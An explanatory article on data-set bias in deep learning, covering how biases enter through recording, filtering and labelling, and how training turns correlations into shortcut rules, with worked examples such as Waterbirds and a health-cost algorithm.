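# Data-set bias in deep learning: how neural networks absorb societal, linguistic, cultural and heuristic biases, and how to detect and reduce them

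## What data-set bias is and how a neural network learns from data

In machine learning, data-set bias is a systematic difference between the data a model learns from and the situations, people or judgements it has to serve. Collecting more data will fill gaps that arose by chance, but a systematic gap, caused by how people gathered the data, can remain however much they collect. An automatic photo checker for New Zealand passports once rejected an Asian man's picture with the message that his eyes were closed. Dignum and Bensch suggest in *Bias in Machine Learning* that the checker may have learned from too few pictures of Asian men.

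Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, is especially vulnerable to data-set bias because the networks learn their rules from examples instead of having them written by hand.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network (philosophers and cognitive scientists still use the older term "connectionist model") consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the basic design, in which input units hold the raw values, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Every later unit multiplies each value it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and passes on the sum, usually after squeezing it into a fixed range or setting it to zero if it falls below a threshold. Output units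 hold the answer. Because all the units do much the same calculation, what a network can do depends mostly on its weights.

Training finds the weights. They start at random values. The network receives an example, its output differs from the desired one, and the training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer. Backpropagation is the procedure that calculates that direction for each weight, and the repeated shifting is called gradient descent. If $E(w)$ is the error the network makes with weights $w$, one step is

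$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla E(w)$$

where the gradient $\nabla E(w)$ lists how fast the error rises as each weight rises, and $\eta$ is a small step size. After very many steps the network may also give correct outputs for inputs it never met in training. This is generalization, and it is the reason for training a network at all.

The training procedure does not specify which properties of the input the network should use. Suppose the task is to sort photographs of faces into male and female. The training set contains only pixels and labels. If most of the men were photographed outdoors, weights that respond to daylight would reduce the error, just as weights that respond to jawlines would.

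### Empirical risk minimization

The quantity that training reduces has a standard definition. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, starts from the risk of a rule, meaning its expected loss over every case the world might produce:

$$R(w) = \int L\big(y, f(x,w)\big)\, dP(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ the right answer, $f(x,w)$ the model's answer, $L$ a measure of how bad the mismatch is, and $P$ the distribution that the cases come from. Nobody knows $P$. So the learner replaces the risk with the average loss on the $n$ training examples,

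$$E(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i,w)\big)$$

and looks for the weights that make this smallest. That is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, $E(w)$ is simply the share of training examples the model gets wrong. (Networks train on a smoother loss, since a bare count of mistakes has no slope for gradient descent to follow.)

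ERM rewards anything that lowers the average, and every example carries the same weight, $1/n$. If the examples fall into groups, with $n_g$ members and average loss $E_g$ in group $g$, then

$$E = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} E_g$$

A group that makes up 2.5% of the data can therefore add at most 2.5 percentage points to the error rate, even if the model gets every member wrong. The formula also has no term for why the model got an answer right. Vapnik's argument for ERM assumes that all the examples come independently from one fixed distribution, the same one the model will later be used on, and much data-set bias violates that assumption.

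### Three senses of "bias"

Researchers use the word "bias" for quite different things. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, sorted 6,520 articles by topic and found that some treated bias as a statistical parameter to tune rather than as something undesirable.

One of these meanings is inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others. Infinitely many functions fit any finite data set perfectly, and most of them only memorize it. Without a preference among them, a learner has no basis for predicting a new case. The preference can be bad, however. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of a learner that fits only straight lines, $y = Ax + B$. If the truth is $y = x^2$, it will stay wrong however much data it gets. In a neural network, the preferences come from the architecture,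 the training algorithm and the loss, and researchers do not fully understand all of them.

In statistics, bias usually means that a sample or an estimate departs from the truth in a consistent direction. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) tentatively traces the idea that bias is bad to the statistician Ronald Fisher. For example, an online survey about computer use attracts people who like technology, so it overstates how much the public uses computers. Doubling the number of respondents doesn't correct this.

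Bias in the sense familiar from the news is unfair treatment of people, and it can arise without any statistical distortion. If a firm promoted few women for thirty years because its managers preferred men, its records may be complete and accurate, and a model that learns from them will still rank women low. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this historical bias, where a variable in the data depends on a sensitive characteristic when in principle it should not. The data match the firm's past but not the judgement the firm now wants, which is why the definition of data-set bias at the start includes judgements as well as situations and people.

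Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, propose a single definition in which every bias breaks some standard of symmetry, whether between a model and reality, between the treatment of different groups, or between a system's reasoning and ideal reasoning. A system can break one of these standards while meeting the others. They advise anyone who calls a system biased to name the standard it breaks and explain whether breaking it is bad in that case. This is good advice because a method that corrects a distorted sample may do nothing when the data accurately record unfair decisions.

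### Four kinds of learned bias

Societal bias is a learned association or error that disadvantages people based on gender, race, age, religion or similar attributes. Dignum and Bensch mention a data set in which the label "cooking" appears disproportionately often with women. A photo app trained on it might tag a man at a stove as a woman.

Linguistic bias occurs when a system serves people worse, or judges them less favourably, because of their language or dialect. An example is a phone assistant that understands a London newsreader the first time but makes a Glaswegian repeat every request.

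A model has a cultural bias if it treats the values, facts and customs of some societies as the default. For example, a chatbot asked for wedding-dress ideas might suggest only white dresses, though many Indian and Chinese brides wear red.

Heuristic bias is a rule of thumb, learned from data, that replaces the intended reasoning. One well-known case involves models that judge whether two sentences agree or contradict each other. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out that words such as "never" and "nobody" are strongly associated with contradiction in a standard data set for this task, which was written by crowd workers. A model can do well on that data set by answering "contradiction" whenever one of those words appears. It will then fail on "The shop is closed on Sundays" and "The shop never opens on Sundays", which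 agree. The rule of thumb may also be a human habit of judgement recorded in the data, such as a preference for whichever option comes first. But Waters and Honenberger cite work in which rules of thumb improved accuracy, particularly where conditions of use differed a lot from those of training.

The four kinds of bias overlap. For example, a hiring model that gives lower scores to candidates who use a dialect common in one ethnic group has both a linguistic and a societal bias.

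### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature is a property of the input that is relevant to the right answer in every context where the model is used, such as an animal's shape when the task is to recognize cows. A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in all of those contexts, such as the grass that most photographed cows stand on. A learned rule that relies on a spurious feature is called a shortcut.

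In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. Testing on new images made the same way cannot show which rule the network learned, because all three give the right answers. When the researchers broke the link between position and object, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had learned position.

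Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for any correlation in which neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found that very few machine-learning papers use that definition. Researchers instead call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a person would not use it, or because using it does harm. The definition above is based on failure on new data. The choice of definition matters in one of Bell and Wang's examples, where tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon drives both. A statistician would call this correlation spurious, but it is stable, and a model that relied on it might predict tides fairly well.

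Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on where people will use the model. A context is the setting that data come from, such as a hospital, country, dialect or subject area, within which correlations are stable. Papers also call it an "environment" or "domain". A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. For example, cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand are four groups. A new context often has the same groups but in different sizes. Cows on sand are rare in photographs from Swiss farms but less rare in photographs from Goa, where cattle wander onto the beach.

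### A worked example with 1,000 bird photos

A hypothetical data set has 500 photos of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of each kind. Two rules could classify these photos. The background rule labels a photo "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" if it is land. The shape rule uses only the bird's shape, and because some birds are hard to make out, it is right 90% of the time for every combination of bird and background.

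| Group | Photos | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| **Average over all photos** | 1,000 | **95%** | **90%** |
| **Worst group** | | **0%** | **90%** |

The empirical risk, measured as the fraction of mistakes, is 0.05 for the background rule and 0.10 for the shape rule, so ERM selects the background rule. That rule would also do better on new photos with the same 95% match between bird and background, but the ranking reverses once enough birds appear on the wrong background.

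Letting the model use both clues does not help. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 140 of the 1,000 photos. The background rule is right on 95 of those and the shape rule on 45, so the most accurate way to combine them is to follow the background every time. Following the shape would give higher average accuracy only if the shape rule were right more than 95% of the time.

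Worst-group accuracy gives the opposite verdict. It is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst,

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g$$

and by this measure the shape rule wins by 90 to 0. The catch is that somebody has to know which groups to check.

Waterbirds, a real benchmark, has the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) and land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. Unlike in the simplified example, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the group sizes as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on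 water.

With ordinary ERM training, Sagawa and colleagues' network reached 97.3% average accuracy on new photos and 60.0% in the worst group. It had classified every training photo correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A real network is therefore not limited to the two rules in the table, and it can fit the exceptions in its training set but still fail on new ones. Roder and Schweighofer got 93.6% and 74.9%, but they stopped training early and computed the average differently.

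The gap also appears in general-purpose models with no training on Waterbirds. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two networks that learned to match images with captions. CLIP scored 74.5% on average and 51.3% in its worst group, while SigLIP 2 scored 72.4% and 50.9%. In Roder and Schweighofer's test, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 86.5% and 70.6% when explicitly instructed to ignore the background. Mislabelled birds may also account for some of these errors. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three of the species labelled as waterbirds are really landbirds, so a model that classifies them correctly loses points.

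## How bias enters a data set

The landbirds in Waterbirds got their wrong labels late in the data set's construction. Before anyone labels an example, people have to record and collect it, and examples from the web usually have to pass a filter. Bias can enter at each step, and a later step can make an earlier skew worse.

### What people record

Large language models learn mostly from web text, and some people write far more of it than others. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined the sources that model builders treat as good writing. Wikipedia has long had too few editors who are women or from rural areas. Of the ten people whom English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents and only one, Queen Victoria, is a woman. Another common source is a collection of web pages that users of the forum site Reddit linked to and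 voted up. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men. In a public copy of the collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million English documents taken from the web archive of the nonprofit Common Crawl. They looked up server locations for a sample of 175,000 pages and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. The real gap is probably smaller, because server location is a rough guide to where a page comes from. A newspaper in Lagos, for example, may rent a server in Virginia.

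C4 also contains machine-translated English. Its largest source is Google's patent site, and more than 10% of the patents come from offices that require a language other than English. Google machine-translates these patents if no English version exists, sometimes from text that software extracted from a scan, introducing spelling mistakes.

### Name that data set

People who build data sets choose from the material available, and a classifier can detect patterns left by their choices. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known data sets and trained a simple classifier to identify which data set an image came from. The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

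Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from five collections, to check whether the classifier had been relying on differences in subject, such as city streets in one collection and countryside in another. It still identified the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection had mostly side views of cars, and another had many racing cars.

They suggested four causes:

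- Selection bias arises when collectors prefer certain kinds of image, such as street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns.
- Capture bias comes from photographers, who tend to shoot the same object in similar ways.
- Label bias occurs when one person writes "lawn" and another writes "grass".
- Negative set bias concerns the examples of what a thing is not. A car detector learns from pictures without cars as well as pictures with them, and if the pictures without cars are too uniform, it may mistake unfamiliar objects for cars.

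Torralba and Efros measured negative set bias by testing detectors against the pooled negatives of six data sets. Performance fell by about 20% for three of the data sets.

Because the collections differed, car classifiers did worse on images from collections other than their own. They averaged 53.4 on new images from their own collection but 27.5 on images from the others, on a scale where 100 means that every picture with a car ranks above every picture without one. Two of the classifiers for people, however, did better on average on the other collections than on their own, largely because some of those collections were very easy.

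In the following decade, researchers built much larger and more varied collections, partly in response to such findings. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them: YFCC (100 million photos from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned web images) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl). They trained a neural network on a million images from each and tested it on new images. It correctly identified the collection for 84.7% of them, where chance is 33.3%. Twenty researchers who could browse the labelled training images without a time limit averaged 45.4%.

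The result holds for other trios too. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and accuracy was above 62% in every case and above 80% in 16. Even a network with 7,000 weights reached 72.4% on the original three.

To test whether the network relied on a technical trace, such as the way each collection compressed its files, Liu and He blurred the images, added noise or shrank them, both in training and in testing. Accuracy fell, but it was still 68.4% at 32 by 32 pixels. As a control, they trained a network to tell apart three random samples from YFCC alone. It could memorize small training sets but did no better than chance on new images. So the original network had learned real differences between the collections, although Liu and He could not say exactly which. The human players mentioned white backgrounds in DataComp and people and scenery in YFCC.

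### The same game with web text

Neural networks can also tell large text data sets apart, even though many of these start from the same archive. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) studied C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, whose makers all started from Common Crawl and used similar steps to select English pages, drop poor ones and remove duplicates. A fairly small language model, trained to identify the source of a single passage, was right 74.8% of the time, where chance is 33.3%. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, it was right 88% of the time. Two machine-learning researchers who tried the same two-way task averaged 63%, where chance is 50%.

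To find out which features reveal the data set a passage came from, Mansour and Heckel had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the C4 and FineWeb passages, then trained a new classifier on the rewritten text. They also tried removing the formatting and counting words regardless of order.

| Version of the text | Accuracy, C4 or FineWeb |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, format kept | 83.2% |
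| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Original wording, line breaks and lists removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten, with line breaks and lists discouraged | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting evidently matters a lot, but some of the difference remains when wording and layout are both changed. Mansour and Heckel conclude that format, vocabulary and subject matter all contribute.

The differences also pass into models. Mansour and Heckel took three language models that had each learned from a single collection (RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu), gave each model one word or word fragment to start from, and let it write. A classifier trained only on the original collections then named the source of 89.15% of the generated passages. On passages from the collections themselves it scored 89.76%, so almost nothing had been lost. (These figures are higher than 74.8% because two of the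 three collections are unusually distinctive. DCLM-Baseline has blank lines between many sentences, and FineWeb-Edu is mostly educational.)

A classifier can tell data sets apart by any difference, even blank lines, so its success doesn't prove that a collection harms anyone. Mansour and Heckel at first called these differences "bias" but switched to "fingerprints" so that readers would not think of prejudice. Liu and He similarly point out that a data set of indoor furniture would be mostly free of social bias but would represent the world extremely badly.

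A low score in the game does not show that the collections are unbiased either. If two collections both showed women in nine out of ten kitchen scenes, the classifier could not use that skew to tell them apart. The control experiment has the same limit. Its three samples of YFCC, which Liu and He describe as truly unbiased, are unbiased only relative to each other, because every picture came from Flickr.

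The differences can still affect performance. Mansour and Heckel used perplexity, where lower is better, to measure how well small models predicted new text. On RefinedWeb passages, a model trained on C4 scored 46.1 and one trained on RefinedWeb scored 35.1. A model trained on an equal mixture of seven collections, with the same total amount of text, scored 37.4. It also beat all the single-collection models on two outside benchmarks, which is a fairly good argument for mixing sources.

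### What filters remove

Raw web archives are full of spam, pornography, menus and computer code, so data-set makers discard most of what they find. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), the developers blocked 4.6 million domains and scored web addresses for suspicious words. They then dropped about 50% of the documents for not being in English, 24% of the rest for poor quality, and 12% as duplicates.

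A filter changes the balance between two groups whenever it passes them at different rates. Suppose the raw data contain $n_A$ documents from group A and $n_B$ from group B, and the filter passes the fractions $p_A$ and $p_B$. The ratio between the groups afterwards is

$$\frac{n_A}{n_B} \times \frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

The effects of successive filters multiply. Three filters that each pass A's documents 90% as often as B's would together reduce A's documents by 27% relative to B's.

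A blocklist is the crudest kind of filter. The makers of C4 deleted every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues sorted documents by dialect, using a statistical model built from tweets and US census data, and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. By the formula above, African American English shrank by 38% relative to White-aligned English.

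But the blocklist doesn't explain most of the shortage. African American English makes up 0.07% of the finished C4, and restoring the blocked documents would raise that only to about 0.1%. Either very little of the dialect reached the blocklist stage, or a dialect model built for tweets fails to recognize it in web pages.

The list also removed many documents it was not meant to. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. Most of the deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" seem to have been the kind the list was meant to remove, but in a small sample checked by hand, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not.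 Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists at all, and want data-set makers to document what they leave out as well as what they keep.

A quality filter selects text that resembles chosen sources. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from random web pages, and used its scores to choose which web pages to keep. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from the published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas got higher scores.

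Each of these effects is modest when the others are held constant. Doubling local home values adds about 1 percentage point to a school's average score, and the difference between an entirely urban county and an entirely rural one is about 7 points. Together, all the school and area characteristics account for only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter has a much larger effect. An opinion piece about Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

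These preferences are harder to accept because the filter's score doesn't track what most people would call quality. The filter gave news from factually unreliable outlets the same scores as news from reliable ones. On essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. The filter mostly favors text about the subjects that newspapers and encyclopedias cover, written in the style they use.

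Researchers often filter image collections with CLIP, the caption-matching network from the Waterbirds tests. CLIP turns each image and its caption into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent them, and the filter keeps the pair if the two embeddings are similar enough. LAION-400M, an image collection that researchers have since audited for stereotypes, used this method. DataComp also used it and kept the top 30% of pairs.

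Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated DataComp's CLIP-filtering step on 12.8 million image-text pairs. Pairs with English text passed 48% of the time, more often than pairs in any other common language, as expected since CLIP was trained on English captions. Captions with LGBTQ+ terms passed less often than those with other identity terms, and images from non-Western websites passed less often than images from Western ones.

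Hong and colleagues also ran face-analysis software on a sample. Images the software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, although the two groups' pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points. The researchers call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already scarce.

The pattern does not hold for every group. When the same faces were sorted by race, images classed as Black passed most often and images classed as Asian least often, with images classed as White in between. A program guessed all these categories from the photographs, and such programs make more mistakes on some groups than on others. The comparison also can't show that CLIP rejected a picture because of who was in it, since some groups' pictures may come from websites with worse captions.

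### Who labels the examples

Many data sets also need labels, and the people who supply them, called annotators, don't always agree. This is a particular problem for toxicity, where several opinions are usually combined into a single label. A 3–2 vote then gives the network the same label as a 5–0 vote, and if most annotators come from outside the group that a comment is about, the network is trained to treat the outsiders' view as correct.

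For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about groups such as Muslims, Black people and women, half from members of the group and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. When they disagreed, outsiders were usually the ones who called the post toxic, for example with posts about women or LGBTQ+ people. But with posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Existing moderation tools matched the members' labels only 63.6% of the time on average.

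Some of that 27.5% is ordinary disagreement. The judgments are subjective and each side had three people, so two panels from the same group would often disagree too. But members' and outsiders' ratings differed by more than chance would explain, and the direction of the difference depended on the group, which random disagreement wouldn't produce. The posts were machine-generated, so the percentages may not apply to what people write online.

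Other studies differ on which characteristics matter. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that annotators' ethnicity and gender consistently contributed to polarized toxicity labels, while the effect of age varied between data sets. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful to themselves and to others than men did.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that when people labelled tweets as sexist or not, their gender and age had no significant effect, but their region did. For annotators from Africa, the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. The content of the tweet still influenced the label more than the annotator's demographics did.

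These results are compatible because most annotators will agree about a blatant insult, and their backgrounds matter mainly for borderline cases. Hiring a more varied group of annotators won't help much if a majority vote then discards the minority's answers. Annotators who write examples as well as label them can also introduce bias through their wording, such as the "never" and "nobody" that are associated with contradictions in the sentence-pair data.

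### Labels that stand in for something else

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nurses and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm, with access to its inputs, its scores and data on what later happened to the patients. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

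The programme was for people who were very ill, but the algorithm's label was cost, meaning the total medical spending on each patient in the following year. Race was not among its inputs. As a prediction of cost it was fair in the sense of being calibrated, so that patients with the same score went on to cost about the same whatever their race. If $R$ is the score and $C$ the cost, then approximately

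$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[C \mid R, \text{White}]$$

The same equation fails when illness replaces cost. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include difficulty getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A Black patient therefore tends to be sicker than a White patient with the same predicted cost. At the 97th percentile of the score, where patients were automatically put forward for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). Their blood pressure and blood sugar were also worse. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients.

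Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk patients were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

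The 46.5% figure comes from swapping patients whose actual health the researchers already knew, while the 26.7% figure comes from a model that predicted health from the previous year's insurance records. Those records, and the diagnoses in the new label, still depend on a patient having seen a doctor, so a count of conditions may understate illness among people who get less care.

Doctors had a chance to correct the scores, because they made many of the final enrollment decisions. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

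## How training turns a correlation into a rule

Recording, filtering and labelling leave many correlations in a data set, and training determines which of them a network relies on. In the example with 1,000 bird photos, empirical risk minimization selected the background rule because it was right more often than the shape rule. But networks can also rely on a less accurate feature if it is easier to learn.

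### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label in the training data, and its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In a bird photo, the background colour is highly available because it fills most of the picture. The shape of the bill is less available because it covers few pixels and takes more processing to recognize.

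To vary the two properties separately, Hermann and colleagues built artificial data. Each example has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other, so its sign usually matches the label. Its predictivity is

$$\rho = \Pr\big(\text{sign}(z) = y\big)$$

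The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, which requires a $\mu$ of 1.28. The shortcut's predictivity was the same or lower.

The network's input is a list of 100 numbers that mixes the two features:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available but adds no information, just as recording heights in millimetres instead of metres adds none.

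Some reliance on the shortcut is justified, because two imperfect clues together predict the label better than either one alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with an optimal classifier, which they found using linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method. For a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut, whatever the values of $\alpha$.

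They then tested the network on 900 points covering all combinations of the two features. If $a_s$ is the share of points where the network's answer matches the sign of the shortcut, and $a_c$ the share where it matches the core feature, their measure of reliance amounts to

$$\text{reliance} = |2a_s - 1| - |2a_c - 1|$$

A network's reliance is 1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the core feature. Its shortcut bias is its reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

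When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one that was more available. If the gap in availability was large enough, they relied more on this shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one such case, the shortcut bias was 0.53.

The bias also depended on the network. Hermann and colleagues trained different networks on the same data, in which the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature but right only 85% of the time. Networks with more layers had a larger bias. Linear networks, whose units only add and multiply, were relatively unbiased, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units, such as ReLU units (which set negative sums to zero), produced a bias.

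The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image. The circle's colour was the shortcut feature and the square's colour was the core feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, favoured the circle's colour when the circle was larger than the square. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network favoured the circle's colour even when it was the less reliable clue.

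Networks may rely on backgrounds partly because backgrounds usually cover more of a photo than the object does. Hermann and colleagues tested this idea on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive of the label, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or turning the background grey each improved accuracy on those photos. These changes didn't alter how often the background matched the label, so predictivity alone can't explain the network's preference for backgrounds.

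Hermann and colleagues also proved a version of the result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. ReLU networks are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $\alpha\mu$, whereas linear networks are not biased toward the more available feature. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 has a $\mu$ of 1.04, so it would overtake the core feature once its amplification was about 1.24 times the core feature's. The proof uses several approximations, and it shows the direction of the bias but not how much the bias reduces accuracy.

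### Why easy features come first

Training learns some features faster than others, and a quantity called the neural tangent kernel describes the difference. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the kernel is

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x')$$

which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on the other. In extremely wide networks the kernel barely changes during training, so theorists often treat it as fixed.

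With squared error as the loss, the outputs on the training set then follow a simple equation:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\eta K (f - y)$$

Here $f$ lists the network's outputs on all the training examples, $y$ lists the desired outputs, $\eta$ is the step size and $t$ is training time. The kernel has special directions $v_i$, its eigenvectors, which it stretches by a factor $\lambda_i$ without turning them. Each direction is a pattern of outputs across the training set. One might be roughly "high for photos with water, low for photos with land", and another might separate webbed feet from claws. If the outputs start at zero, the error that remains along each direction is

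$$\langle v_i, y - f \rangle = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t} \langle v_i, y \rangle$$

as Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) set out in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and $t = 5$. Along a direction with $\lambda = 10$, the remaining error is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7% of what it was at the start. Along a direction with $\lambda = 1$ it is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. The slower direction needs until $t = 50$ to catch up.

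Availability affects these speeds. In a linear network the kernel is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs, so making a feature 64 times as strong multiplies its contribution to the kernel by $64^2$, or 4,096.

How often the feature is right matters too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition that combines the two for a linear model. If the shortcut has strength $\beta_s$ and matches the label in a fraction $p$ of examples, and the core feature has strength $\beta_c$ and always matches, the shortcut dominates when

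$$\beta_s (2p - 1) > \beta_c$$

The left side is proportional to the first update to the shortcut's weight, and the right side to the first update to the core feature's weight. A shortcut that matches the label 95% of the time gets the larger update if it is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature, while one that matches 75% of the time must be more than twice as strong.

According to the equation for the remaining error, the network eventually learns every direction with a positive $\lambda$, and the training error goes to zero. A head start therefore doesn't by itself explain why the preference lasts.

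### Gradient starvation

Part of the answer is that most classifiers train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss on one example is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m = y f(x)$ is positive if the network is right and grows with its confidence. The example's pull on the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

This is 0.5 at the start, when $m = 0$, and falls to 0.12 at $m = 2$ and 0.007 at $m = 5$. Once an easy feature has made the network confident about an example, that example contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and showed that a feature present in most examples of a class slows the learning of a rarer one.

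In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved bands of points. When a straight line couldn't separate the bands, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly to open a narrow gap between the bands. This time the network separated them by horizontal position alone, and the boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

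In a simplified network with two features whose learning is linked, strengthening the stronger feature provably reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

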